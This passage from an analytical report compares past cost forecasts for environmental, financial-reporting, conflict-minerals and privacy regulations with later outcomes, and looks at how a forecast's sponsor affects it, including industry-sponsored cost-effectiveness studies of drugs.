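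Truck dealers have made a similar complaint about EPA. NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, concluded in a published study that the emissions rules for heavy trucks built between 2004 and 2010 cost two to five times what EPA had estimated. *ATD Study*, an article in the trade magazine Truckinginfo, reported that EPA had predicted an increase of $5,000 a truck and the dealers found one of more than $21,000. Part of their evidence was the surcharges that manufacturers printed on invoices, such as the $9,200 or more that Peterbilt added in 2010.

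The dealers had a motive to report high costs, because they were using the study to oppose new fuel economy rules. Manufacturers also decide for themselves how much of a price increase to attribute to regulation. But the Peterbilt surcharge alone is nearly twice what EPA had forecast for all the rules together, and Peterbilt would have had to attribute a large unrelated price increase to the rules to account for that gap.

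### Hodges's dozen

The most quoted evidence against industry's forecasts comes from collections of past cases. *Falling Prices* (Hodges 1997), a paper for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, covers twelve environmental and workplace rules. According to Simpson, the cost forecasts for all twelve were too high, and eleven were more than double the later figure.

Simpson describes these as industry's forecasts and therefore finds the result unsurprising. But Hodges and the economist Eban Goodstein also reviewed each case in The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, and most of the forecasts there came from outside industry.

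| Rule | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos at work | OSHA's consultant | More than twice the later figure | Two later studies |
| Benzene | Chemical industry | $350,000 per plant | Almost nothing, because plants switched to other chemicals |
| CFCs | EPA | $3.55 per kilogram | $2.45, estimated three years before the phase-out was due to end |
| CFCs in car air conditioners | Carmakers | $650 to $1,200 per car | $40 to $400 |
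| Coke ovens, 1976 | OSHA's contractor | $200 million to over $1 billion | $160 million |
| Coke ovens, 1987 | EPA | About $4 billion | $250 million to $400 million, a forecast from 1991 |
| Cotton dust | OSHA's consultant | $700 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Halons in fire extinguishers | A United Nations committee | No cost figure | None |
| Strip mining | Not named | $6 to $12 per ton of coal | 50 cents to $1 |
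| Sulphur dioxide | Industry and EPA | $1,500 and $750 per ton | About $100 |
| Vinyl chloride | OSHA's consultant | $109 million a year, for a weaker limit | $20 million a year |

Only three of the eleven cases have a forecast that the article attributes to industry. Six forecasts come from regulators or their consultants, so the list is as much evidence about official estimates as about lobbying. Two cases compare one forecast with a later forecast. In the 1987 coke oven case, both figures predate the rule, which EPA issued in 1993. The halon case has no cost figures. It concerns a committee that couldn't agree in 1989 whether a phase-out was possible and decided in 1993 that it was.

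The 1976 coke oven figures are also hard to compare. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend $93 million on equipment and $34 million a year on running costs. A later survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million in 1977. But the survey figure covers only one year, while firms could spread the equipment spending over several, and some of the firms hadn't fully complied.

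Goodstein and Hodges wrote that the forecast exceeded the actual cost in every case they could find, though they also reported an exception for cleaning up existing pollution. In 1972, EPA estimated that sewage treatment would cost $12.6 billion, and spending over the next nine years passed $160 billion. Two years after Goodstein and Hodges, Harrington and colleagues searched more widely and also found accurate forecasts and underestimates.

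### The Stockholm cases

Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute looked more directly at what companies said during government negotiations on acid rain in Europe, catalytic converters, European fuel standards, the US Clean Air Act, and the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Oosterhuis and colleagues report that in all five cases, complying cost industry less than it had predicted. The Stockholm researchers published their findings in a 1999 report and then in a journal article by Haq, Bailey and colleagues (2001), *Determining the costs to industry of environmental regulation*.

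*Cry Wolf* (2015), by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, retells and updates many of these cases. In the 1980s, the board that ran Britain's power stations predicted that limits on sulphur and nitrogen emissions would raise the cost of generating electricity by 25 to 30 percent. According to ChemSec, the limits that became law had no significant effect on that cost. The German power companies' association warned that costs there would be twice what the Federal Environment Agency expected, but the agency's figure turned out to be about right.

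Forecasts in other Stockholm cases are harder to judge. Carmakers forecast that catalytic converters would cost £400 to £600 a car, and ChemSec compares this with the £30 to £50 that manufacturers later charged retailers for a converter. But the rules also led carmakers to fit better engines and fuel systems, and ChemSec concedes that figures for the other costs are hard to get. So ChemSec is comparing the forecast cost of all the changes to a car with the price of one part. Its other evidence, that car prices didn't jump when the rules came in, is more persuasive.

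### Sulphur dioxide at $1,500 a ton

The best-known failed forecast was of the price of the sulphur dioxide permits that the US Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Each permit allows a power station to emit one ton, and companies can trade them. Industry forecast up to $1,500 per permit and EPA forecast $750, but permits sold for around $100 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999. EPA's head, Carol Browner, cited the industry forecast to Congress in 1997 while defending new limits on smog and soot.

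This comparison is flawed because a permit's price reflects the cost of removing one more ton of pollution with the equipment already in place, not the average cost of removal. A company will buy a permit only if that is cheaper than removing another ton itself. If a company expects expensive permits and builds a scrubber, it can then remove extra tons cheaply, so it removes as many as it can and needs fewer permits. If many companies do this, the price of permits collapses, but they still have to pay for their scrubbers.

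Something similar happened in the programme's first phase, which began in 1995 and covered only some power stations. Harrington and colleagues judge that the forecast of its total cost was accurate, because companies spent heavily on scrubbers and on cutting emissions more than required so they could save permits for later.

Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, called the usual comparison "apples-to-oranges". They put the average cost at about $200 a ton, at the low end of the range of the original forecasts. Their work was itself partly supported by the Edison Electric Institute, the power companies' trade association.

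The size of the forecast error depends on the measure used. All the figures below the first row of this table are from Harrington and colleagues, and the forecasts among them come from a 1990 study by the consultancy ICF.

| Measure | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Permit price | $1,500 (industry), $750 (EPA) | About $100 in 1997 |
| Cost of the next ton, first phase | $199 to $226 | $180 |
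| Total cost, first phase | $450 million to $860 million a year | $726 million or $832 million in 1995 |
| Cost of the next ton, second phase | $564 to $740 | $291, or $276 to $498 |
| Total cost, second phase | $1.6 billion to $5.3 billion a year | $1.0 billion, or $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion |

EPA's $750 looks like a forecast for the second phase, which began in 2000 and covered many more power stations, so comparing it with a 1997 price mixes the two phases. The second-phase figures on the right were also forecasts, made in 1997 and 1998. Oosterhuis and colleagues cite a later estimate, based on actual results, of $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. The official forecast for the programme as enacted was $2.3 billion to $6.0 billion, which was too high by a factor of between 1.6 and 6.

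Industry's forecast was worse than EPA's, though it was never really fifteen times the actual cost. Goodstein and Hodges, who had good reason to favour the larger number, thought that EPA's forecast was two to four times the real cost and industry's four to eight times. Much of the fall in costs came from low-sulphur coal, which railway deregulation had made cheap to haul from the western states. Competition from this coal helped to halve the price of scrubbers between 1990 and 1995. The rule gave companies a reason to use the coal but didn't make it cheap, and an honest forecaster could easily have missed the saving.

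In 1990 the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author wrote a report on the same law for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies. It predicted that the part of the law on toxic air pollution would cause at least 20,000 people to lose their jobs, most of them workers at coke ovens, which make fuel for steel plants. Hahn assumed that the ovens would have to close because the available controls cost too much, and he left out improvements in technology because they were hard to predict.

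Congress set aside money to retrain workers who lost their jobs because of the law. In nearly seven years, fewer than 7,000 people received help, and none of them came from a closed coke oven. Most were miners of high-sulphur coal who lost their jobs because of the acid rain limits, which the forecast of 20,000 lost jobs hadn't covered. The count leaves out people who lost their jobs and never applied for help, but they are unlikely to add up to 20,000, because production at coke ovens and blast furnaces was rising.

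### Air conditioners without CFCs

In 1993 carmakers forecast that phasing out CFCs, then used as the coolant in car air conditioners, would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car. By 1997 the estimate of the actual cost was $40 to $400. Because both ranges are wide, the forecast could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 30 times the actual cost.

Neither Goodstein and Hodges nor ChemSec, which repeats their figures, explains how the carmakers reached their estimate. During the negotiations over the ozone treaty, the European chemical industry association argued that a phase-out would mean redesigning and re-equipping large parts of industry, and that no alternatives would appear in the foreseeable future. On those assumptions, a cost of $1,000 a car is believable.

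By 1993 the forecast's assumptions were out of date. Harrington and colleagues quote the economist James Hammitt, who found that most new American cars had used a substitute coolant since 1991. Unexpected innovation, the usual excuse for a high forecast, therefore doesn't explain this one well. Perhaps the carmakers were counting the cost of redesigning whole models, or were exaggerating.

Some firms that used CFCs saved money by replacing them. The electronics company Nortel, which cleaned its products with CFCs, spent $1 million on new equipment and saved $4 million on chemicals and waste disposal. Some forecasts of the cost of the whole phase-out were too high and others too low. Oosterhuis and colleagues report that the ones published shortly after the treaty seem to have been too low, partly because governments then brought the deadlines forward.

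### REACH and 2.35 million German jobs

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to supply safety data for the chemicals they make or import. Before the EU adopted it in 2006, it attracted some of the largest cost forecasts on record for an environmental law. The Federation of German Industries paid the consultancy Arthur D. Little to study the White Paper that first outlined the law. According to ChemSec, the study predicted that Germany could lose up to 2.35 million jobs and 6.4 percent of its GDP. A second study, of a later draft, lowered the forecast to 1.74 million jobs and 4.7 percent of GDP.

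France's chemical industry association and government jointly hired another consultancy, Mercer, which forecast costs of €29 billion to €54 billion over ten years and up to 670,000 lost jobs. When the final proposal came out, Mercer reduced its forecast to €28 billion and 360,000 lost jobs.

The European Commission, which had proposed the law and wanted it to pass, forecast that it would cost the chemical industry and its customers across the Union €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion over 15 years. Per year, Mercer's first forecast for France alone was 8 to 29 times the Commission's forecast for the whole Union. The Commission's figure was roughly the cost of complying, whereas the studies for industry estimated damage to the wider economy. Most of the 2.35 million jobs must have come from knock-on effects, since the head of Britain's chemical industry association spoke in 2002 of "hundreds of thousands"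 of jobs in the industry across Europe.

ChemSec cites a 2012 review for the Commission, in which consultants found that registering chemicals had cost firms about 1 percent of their annual turnover and that the law had had no sizeable effect on consumer prices. Those findings are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one in the German forecast. But the review came only six years into a law that took effect in stages until 2018, and neither finding is about jobs.

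The review doesn't clearly support the Commission's forecast either. The economist Frank Ackerman had calculated that a total cost of €3.5 billion, near the middle of the Commission's range, would raise the average price of chemicals by one sixteenth of 1 percent. A registration cost of 1 percent of turnover is 16 times that increase. The firms that had registered by 2012 may not have been typical, and some may have reported a one-off expense, so this is at most weak evidence that the Commission's forecast was too low. Still, the evidence suggests that the outcome lay between the two forecasts, and much closer to the Commission's.

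The German forecast was also never tested, because the law changed before it passed. Between the White Paper and the final vote, lawmakers exempted polymers, required less data on chemicals made in small amounts, and dropped a general duty of care. The industry's forecasts may have helped bring about those changes. If so, they helped lower the actual cost, which critics now cite as evidence that the industry exaggerated.

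### A price for every rule at once

Some sponsors have tried to estimate the total cost of existing regulations. These totals aren't forecasts, but lobbyists and lawmakers use them the same way. In 2010 the Office of Advocacy of the US Small Business Administration, which represents small firms within the government, published a report by Nicole Crain and Mark Crain that put the annual cost of federal regulation at $1.75 trillion. Members of Congress cited it in support of bills to restrict new rules.

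Congress's own research staff then took the number apart. Their report, the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* (2011), shows that more than 70 percent of the total, $1.236 trillion, depended on a single index of "regulatory quality" published by the World Bank. The calculation had four steps:

1. The index runs from about −2.5 to +2.5, and the United States scored 1.579 in 2008. The Crains treated 2.5 as the least possible regulation, which left a gap of 0.921.
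2. They ran a regression on 25 rich countries and found that one extra point on the index went with 9.4 percent more GDP per person.
3. They multiplied 0.921 by 9.4 percent and got 8.7 percent.
4. They applied this to an American GDP of $14.2 trillion.

Aart Kraay, one of the economists who built the index, wrote to the Crains that they had misread it. The index measures how good people think a country's regulation is, not how little of it there is. Finland and Sweden rank above the United States. A score of 2.5 isn't a maximum, and no country reaches it. Kraay suggested using a real country for comparison. When the research staff used Ireland, which had the highest score in 2008, the estimated cost fell from $1.236 trillion to $448 billion.

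Even that smaller figure is valid only if regulation caused the difference in income. Countries with well-regarded regulators tend to have good courts and schools too, and the regression could hardly separate their effects from regulation's. The Crains didn't share their data, so the staff ran a similar regression on slightly different data and found that the index had no discernible effect on GDP. The Crains replied that in practice the index does reflect how strict regulation is, and that they needed a benchmark with minimal regulation because the government had hired them to estimate the total cost.

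For environmental and workplace rules, the Crains mostly added up costs from older academic studies and the agencies' own forecasts, using the top of the range when an agency gave one. They justified this by saying that some rules had no estimate and that agencies tend to guess low, but reviews of official forecasts have not found that tendency. They left out benefits because the Office of Advocacy hadn't asked for them. One of the report's two peer reviewers wrote, in full: "I looked it over and it's terrific. Nothing to add."

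Mark Crain's previous report for the same office had put the total at $1.1 trillion for 2004. The increase of $639 billion in four years came mainly from a new method for the largest category. The other three categories together had fallen by $6 billion.

### How much of the case against industry holds up

Campaigners assembled much of this evidence, and they chose cases that made their point. The Cry Wolf Project's *EPA Coke Oven Regulation Evidence* links to such collections, including the article by Goodstein and Hodges, and recommends one as a quick look at "the industry's history of exaggeration". People who collect cases to show exaggeration will leave out those that don't fit, such as the brake light.

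The collections also reuse each other's examples. ChemSec's summary presents five comparisons between industry's claims and what happened. Two of them, on car air conditioners and halons, also appear in the article by Goodstein and Hodges. A third, on European fuel standards, instead compares two forecasts by Arthur D. Little, which first predicted a cost of €75 billion to €80 billion and later lowered it by up to 55 percent after seeing results from Sweden and Finland. A fourth concerns the catalytic converter.

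The last example is a ban on certain toxic substances in electronics, which industry said would do irreparable damage. ChemSec compares this prediction with an initial cost of 1.9 percent of turnover. Nobody can calculate how wrong the prediction was because it included no number, and 1.9 percent of turnover is a substantial cost for a business with thin margins.

*Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* quotes a warning that academics, too, may pick rules where they expect a publishable finding. A forecast that was only 10 percent too high is less likely to lead to a paper or be used in a campaign.

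Another difficulty is that the rule may not do what the forecasters expected. British pesticide makers predicted that a European law would ban or restrict 15 percent of pesticides and reduce cereal harvests by 20 to 30 percent. ChemSec counts this as a false alarm because regulators banned almost nothing, and the number of approved pesticides rose from 250 in 2010 to 400 in 2014. This shows that the manufacturers misjudged the regulators, but not what a ban on 15 percent of pesticides would have done to the harvest.

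The comparisons with regulators are the most reliable evidence, because a badly chosen sample affects both forecasters. Industry's forecast was higher in every case here where both are known, and it was usually further from the outcome. It was about double the regulator's for sulphur dioxide permits and German power stations, a little more than double for brake lights, and seven times as high for California's cars. Four cases are too few for a reliable average, but a factor of two is a more realistic guess at industry's extra exaggeration than the factors of ten or fifteen in campaign literature. Where the regulator's forecast was also too high, industry's total error was larger than the gap between the two forecasts.

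Oosterhuis and colleagues found little evidence that companies knowingly supplied biased figures. They note that a high figure may be based on an early draft of the law and remain in the debate after the draft changes. Haq and colleagues recommend that governments commission independent assessments instead of relying on companies' estimates.

Another industry can sometimes check these predictions. Firms that sell pollution controls have a reason to quote low prices, and firms that would benefit from a rule have a reason to dispute its opponents' figures. When Europe was negotiating its fuel standards, carmakers and oil companies at first opposed the changes together. After the carmakers realised that their new engines needed low-sulphur fuel, they began to question the oil companies' cost estimates, pointing to what the fuel already cost in Sweden and Finland.

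## Rules that require reports and audits

Pollution rules often require equipment with list prices, such as scrubbers, filters and catalytic converters. Most AI safety rules instead require tests, risk assessments, audits and incident reports, which cost companies mainly staff time and professional fees. Few researchers have checked forecasts for rules like these, and the results don't follow the pattern found for pollution rules. The best-known American example, a required audit of companies' internal controls, cost far more than the regulator predicted and more than the companies predicted. For a later disclosure rule, the regulator's first cost forecast was too low by a factor of ten, and the main business lobby's was too high by a factor of more than twelve.

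### The audit of internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) of the Act requires the managers of a public company to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. Internal controls are checks that keep the accounts accurate, such as having one person approve a payment and another record it. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls too and report on them.

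The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2003), which regulates American public companies, forecast that its rule would cost an average of $91,000 a year per company, or $1.24 billion a year for all 13,632 companies. SEC staff assumed that the annual report would take 383 hours per company and each quarterly report five, at $200 an hour for company staff and $300 for outside professionals. The 383 hours is an average over three years, and the staff assumed that the work would fall by 75 percent after the first year, so the forecast for the first year alone was about $182,000, twice the average.

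The forecast left out the auditor's report because a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), was going to write the standard for it. Eight commenters had told the SEC that its draft estimate was much too low, and Intel thought it was too low by a factor of at least 100. Few of the commenters offered their own figures. The SEC revised the estimate after talking to several of them.

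Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives, surveyed 217 companies after the first year and found an average cost of $4.36 million, according to CIO Insight's *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive*. That is 48 times the SEC's average, but the comparison exaggerates the SEC's error because the $4.36 million is a first-year cost and includes the auditor's fee. FEI also tends to survey big companies. The 200 in its 2007 survey had average revenues of $6.8 billion, according to its *FEI Survey*.

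SEC (2009), a survey by the regulator's own economists, allows a fairer test of the 2003 estimate. About 35 percent of companies responded, against around 5 percent in most earlier studies, and the audit fees they reported were close to those in their public filings. Roughly 1,700 companies subject to both parts of section 404 gave usable figures for the latest year, with an average cost of $2.33 million. Excluding the $652,000 they attributed to the auditor, the average was about $1.7 million, or $2.9 billion for the group. Even without auditor costs and after several years of practice, these companies reported more than twice the total that the SEC had estimated in 2003 for eight times as many companies.

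The forecast may have been more accurate for small companies. The SEC expected those with revenues under $100 million to spend about 100 hours a year, or roughly $45,000 in the first year at its hourly rates. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a study of smaller companies by Lord & Benoit, a consultancy that specialises in the Act, found that the managers' assessment cost $53,724 on average. But in the SEC's 2009 survey, companies that needed only the managers' assessment reported a median cost of $162,000 and an average of $336,000. These figures range from about 1.2 to 7.5 times the forecast.

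The companies' own forecasts were also too low, although they had more reason to exaggerate than the SEC did. According to FERF, FEI's research arm, the companies it surveyed in January 2004 expected to spend $1.93 million on average, and those it surveyed in July expected $3.14 million, for forecast ratios of 0.44 and 0.72. The January forecast was likely so low because nobody had yet seen the final auditing standard, which the PCAOB adopted that March. The law had already passed, so companies could no longer stop it with a high figure, but that might explain only an honest forecast, not one that was less than half the outcome.

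### Who decided how much work to do

*Implementing Auditing Standard No. 5*, a PCAOB speech to the board's own inspectors, gives several reasons why the auditor's report added so much to the cost of an audit when Congress had expected it to add little or nothing. Auditors knew that the PCAOB would inspect their work but didn't know what its inspectors would look for, so they decided "to play it as safe as possible". They also worried about lawsuits because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed. Company managers had no guidance of their own, so many of them followed the auditors' standard, which the PCAOB hadn't written for that purpose. The board heard of companies with 20,000 "key controls".

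The SEC's *Commission Statement on Implementation of Internal Control Reporting Requirements* (2005) blamed almost all the significant complaints on "a mechanical, and even overly cautious" way of applying the rules rather than on the rules themselves. The SEC had an interest in that explanation, since it had written one of the rules and approved the other. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its 89-page standard with a 40-page one and dropped several procedures it now considered unnecessary, which suggests that the original standard was partly at fault. For example, auditors no longer had to give a separate opinion on the managers' assessment or start over every year.

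Some of the first-year spending went to overdue work on controls. A 1977 law already required companies to keep adequate controls, but many had never examined theirs properly. The cost of catching up and the benefits of the better controls count as effects of section 404 only if the baseline is what companies were actually doing, rather than what the 1977 law required.

### After the 2007 guidance

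Costs fell after the PCAOB's new standard and new SEC guidance for managers came out in 2007. These are the figures from the SEC's 2009 survey for companies subject to both parts of section 404:

| | Year before the reforms | Year after | Following year, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | $2.87m | $2.33m | $2.03m |
| Median total cost | $1.19m | $1.04m | $905,000 |
| Average paid to outside vendors | $438,000 | $311,000 | $222,000 |
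| Average audit fee attributed to section 404 | $821,000 | $652,000 | Lower still |

The reforms don't explain the whole decline, because costs were already falling. FEI found that costs fell 23 percent in 2006, before the new standard, but auditors' fees barely changed that year. The audit fee in the table fell 21 percent once the standard changed. It seems companies had been learning to do their own part more cheaply, while auditors cut back only when their regulator allowed it.

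That inference depends on companies knowing how much of the audit fee was due to section 404, which auditors don't usually itemise. The same year, FEI found that companies' total audit fees rose by 5 percent, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The SEC's economists also found no statistically significant fall in costs for companies complying for the first time.

Companies learned to cut costs much more slowly than the SEC had assumed. In surveys by Financial Executives International (FEI), the average cost fell from $4.36 million in the first year to about $3.8 million in the second, $2.9 million in the third and $1.7 million in the fourth. The second-year drop was about 13 percent, while the forecast was 75 percent. Even in the fourth year, costs were only about 60 percent below the first-year average, and part of that drop came from a change in which companies responded.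 Those in the *FEI Survey* (2008) had average revenues of $4.7 billion, well below those of the previous year's respondents.

### Conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires public companies to investigate and report whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products might have financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. The SEC, which had to write the rule, first estimated the cost at $71.2 million.

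The National Association of Manufacturers told the SEC that the rule would cost American industry $9 billion to $16 billion. Researchers at Tulane University put the cost at $7.93 billion, relying in part on a survey by IPC, a trade association for electronics manufacturers. IPC then publicised the Tulane result in a press release as a hundred times the SEC's estimate. Thomasnet's *Dodd-Frank Regulations found 100X more costly than SEC estimate* reproduced the release.

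When the SEC issued the final conflict minerals rule in 2012, it forecast first-year costs of $3 billion to $4 billion, around 50 times its initial estimate. It based the new forecast almost exclusively on the manufacturers' and Tulane's calculations, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016). Schwartz and Nelson (2019), in a law-review article of the same title, call the SEC's estimate "baseless".

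Companies filed their first reports under the SEC's conflict minerals rule in 2014. A later tally in The Race to the Bottom's *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High* put their compliance spending at $709.8 million, an average of $545,962 each, which implies about 1,300 companies.

| Forecast | Amount | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, first estimate | $71.2 million | 0.1 |
| SEC, final rule | $3 billion to $4 billion | 4 to 6 |
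| Tulane University | $7.93 billion | 11 |
| National Association of Manufacturers | $9 billion to $16 billion | 13 to 23 |

The Race to the Bottom, a blog on corporate governance, concluded that the SEC's first estimate had come far closer than Tulane's. That is true in dollars, since the SEC was about $640 million too low and Tulane was $7.2 billion too high. As ratios, however, the two errors are nearly the same size. A company that had budgeted for its share of the SEC's $71.2 million estimate would have needed ten times as much.

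The ratios probably make the two outside forecasts look somewhat less accurate than they were, because the tally covers only the companies that had to file. Their suppliers also had to answer questions about where the metal came from, and Tulane had drawn on a survey of firms in the supply chain.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, gave a higher estimate of the actual cost, $4.7 billion, which would make the SEC's final forecast look reasonable. Metals Service Center Institute's *American Action Forum* (2016), a notice from a trade group that opposed the rule, repeats this estimate. Three rounds of reports at the first year's cost would come to $2.1 billion. The lower figure is more convincing because it comes with a breakdown: 59 percent for companies' own staff time, 21 percent for outside help other than IT, 20 percent for IT, and almost nothing for audits.

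Audits cost companies only $650,000 in total because hardly any company had to have one. The National Association of Manufacturers, the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce sued over the rule, and in April 2014 an appeals court ruled that part of it violated companies' freedom of speech. In response, the SEC let companies avoid the independent audit in certain circumstances. The National Law Review counts this among the reasons for the lower cost, along with guidance that excused many products whose only connection to the minerals was a chemical compound. As with the European chemicals law, industry had based its forecast on a stricter rule than the one companies had to follow, and the rule was less strict partly because of industry's own efforts.

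Audits may be the most important difference between the two SEC rules. Section 404 required an outside auditor, who had a reason to ask for more, and complying cost much more than forecast. Most of the audits under the conflict-minerals rule were dropped, and complying cost less than every forecast except the SEC's first. Two cases can't prove that audits made the difference, particularly since that first forecast was far too low even without them.

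### Privacy laws

California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives residents the right to learn what data a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The state's justice department hired a consultancy, mainly to forecast the cost of the department's regulations. To put that cost in perspective, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues, 2019) also roughly estimated that initial compliance with the whole law would cost about $55 billion, or 1.8 percent of the state's output.

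Roland-Holst and colleagues assumed that a firm would spend $50,000 if it had fewer than 20 employees, $100,000 if it had 20 to 100, $450,000 if it had 100 to 500, and $2 million if it had more. Those figures came from a survey by TrustArc, which sells privacy compliance services and had sent the survey only to businesses with more than 500 employees. The $50,000 for the smallest firms is the middle of the lowest band that these large businesses could choose. The researchers acknowledged that they were very possibly overestimating the cost for small firms and called the result an upper bound.

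They also assumed that 75 percent of all Californian businesses would have to comply. The law covers businesses that have revenue above $25 million, handle the data of 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, or make half their revenue from selling data. They estimated that 15,643 firms would meet the revenue test. Nobody knew how many smaller firms would meet one of the other two, since a website with 137 new visitors a day could be enough. With the 75 percent assumption, the total came to 570,066 firms.

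About $20 billion of the $55 billion comes from the 9,858 firms with at least 500 employees. The other $35 billion comes from about 560,000 smaller firms, which TrustArc hadn't surveyed. If only 15,643 firms had to comply, the total would be about $22 billion at the same costs per firm. The official estimate for the regulations alone also depends on how many firms must comply. It runs from $467 million to $16.5 billion over a decade, and almost all of that 35-fold range comes from uncertainty about the number of firms.

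The European Commission had forecast a much lower cost for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it had proposed. Its 2012 impact assessment put the average at about €5,700 a year per firm, and Roland-Holst and colleagues cite another study with a range of €3,000 to €7,200. Their own figures for California imply an average initial cost of $96,000 per firm, under a law they describe as narrower. The European cost would total €57,000 over ten years, which narrows the gap, but the two forecasts are still hard to reconcile.

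Both forecasts cover what firms spend on compliance, but a privacy law can cost a firm more by changing what it does with data. Roland-Holst and colleagues cite evidence that stricter data policies lowered productivity in industries that rely heavily on data. They also cite a study that found the biggest effects among firms that profile people, though it dates from 2012, six years before the GDPR took effect. Developers could also withdraw apps, or investors could put less money into start-ups that depend on personal data. None of these effects would appear in a survey of compliance budgets. Some of them are also an intended result of the law, because a seller of personal data loses money whenever a customer uses the right to stop the sale.

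### Why procedures are harder to price

A forecaster can ask a manufacturer what a scrubber costs, but estimating the cost of a procedure requires guessing how long people will spend on it. For the California regulations, Roland-Holst and colleagues assumed that three employees from different departments would meet for two hours a week for six months, then attributed 10 percent of that time to the regulations and the rest to the law. The guess may be sensible, but nothing in the law's text limits the meetings to six months.

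A pollution limit sets a clear threshold, but a duty to have effective controls doesn't, so whoever reviews the work decides how much is enough. An auditor who asks for too little risks a lawsuit or a bad inspection, while the client pays if the auditor asks for too much. The work can therefore grow even when the rule's text stays the same. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, quotes a member of one company's audit committee who said that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, which the member blamed on changing demands from the PCAOB, the audit regulator. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed since 2007.

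That company may be unusual. GAO found no significant change in audit fees between 2019 and 2023 among the 98 companies it sampled. In the year that companies outgrew an exemption and had to start getting the auditor's report, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, and then levelled off.

The SEC knew how many public companies there were, so its error on section 404 was in the cost per company. California knew much less about how many firms its privacy law would cover. A forecast can be as inaccurate when a law is vague about who must comply as when it is vague about what they must do.

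Forecasters also tend to expect most of the cost at the start, when companies set up new systems. The California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* predicts this for the privacy law. The state's forecast for its later rules on automated decisions and other uses of data is similar, with costs of $3.5 billion in the first full year and an average of $1.08 billion a year over ten years, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce. The section 404 record suggests that costs fall more slowly. But firms can save money by reusing work they did for a similar law. In TrustArc's survey, 83 percent of companies subject to the GDPR expected to use parts of their European programme in California.

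Software is the closest equivalent to the cheap substitutes that made so many forecasts of pollution-control costs too high. GAO reports that companies have invested heavily in AI and other automation for section 404, but that auditors must test each new system in its first year, so costs rise before they can fall. Protiviti, a consultancy that surveys companies about the Act every year, found that their internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, and its representatives credited outsourcing and offshoring. A company that automates its paperwork saves money only if its auditor trusts the result, whereas foundries that switched to a cleaner resin needed only to show a lower formaldehyde level in the air.

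## Forecasts compared by who paid for them

A forecast can be too high because its sponsor wanted a high number or because the future is hard to predict. A dispute over a single forecast rarely shows which, but a large set of similar forecasts can help if interested parties made some and more neutral parties made the rest. Researchers have collected such sets for medical treatments, toll roads and public works.

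### The price of a healthy year

Health services and insurers use cost-effectiveness analyses to decide which treatments to pay for. The analyst divides a treatment's extra cost, compared with usual care, by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it adds. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. For example, a drug that costs $60,000 more than usual care and gives a patient two extra years at a quality of 0.75 adds 1.5 QALYs, so it costs $40,000 per QALY. Buyers compare this figure with a threshold, often $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000, so a lower figure makes a drug easier to sell.

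Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, examined 8,192 analyses from a registry at Tufts University. Industry had sponsored 2,437 of them. Most of the analyses were forecasts, since about 90 percent, sponsored or not, used models, which typically project costs and health well beyond the end of a clinical trial.

| Threshold per QALY | Odds ratio for industry-sponsored analyses |
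|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.06 |
| $100,000 | 2.95 |
| $150,000 | 3.34 |

*Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critique of the field, reports that 78.7 percent of sponsored analyses came in under $50,000 per QALY, the lowest threshold, against 65.4 percent of the others. Sponsored analyses were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to pass, but their odds of passing, meaning the share that passed divided by the share that failed, were about 1.95 times as high (3.7 against 1.9). Xie and Zhou got an odds ratio of 2.06 after allowing for differences in disease and method.

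The odds ratios at the higher thresholds also make the difference between sponsored and independent analyses look larger than it is. If 90 percent of independent analyses met the $150,000 threshold, an odds ratio of 3.34 would mean that about 97 percent of sponsored ones did.

Xie and Zhou's other result is easier to interpret. Among treatments that cost more and improved health, the cost per QALY was 33 percent lower in sponsored analyses than in independent ones. If an independent analyst estimated $60,000 per QALY, a sponsored one would typically estimate about $40,000, which implies 1.5 times as much health for the same money.

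Xie and Zhou compared analyses with each other, not with patients' actual outcomes. Independent analysts may be too pessimistic, in which case the sponsored figures could be more accurate. Companies may also pay for studies of better products, since a company usually knows its trial results before it commissions an analysis and has little reason to commission one for a drug that looks like poor value. Adjusting for disease type doesn't remove this difference between products.

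Studies of a single class of drug partly test whether better products explain sponsors' favourable results, because the products differ less. The review *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study it covered of these cholesterol-lowering drugs favoured the company's own statin, whether the alternative was a placebo or a rival statin. If two companies each find that their own drug is better value than the other's, better products can't explain both results, though different patients, doses or prices might. The gap between sponsored and independent studies was especially wide for people who didn't yet have heart disease.

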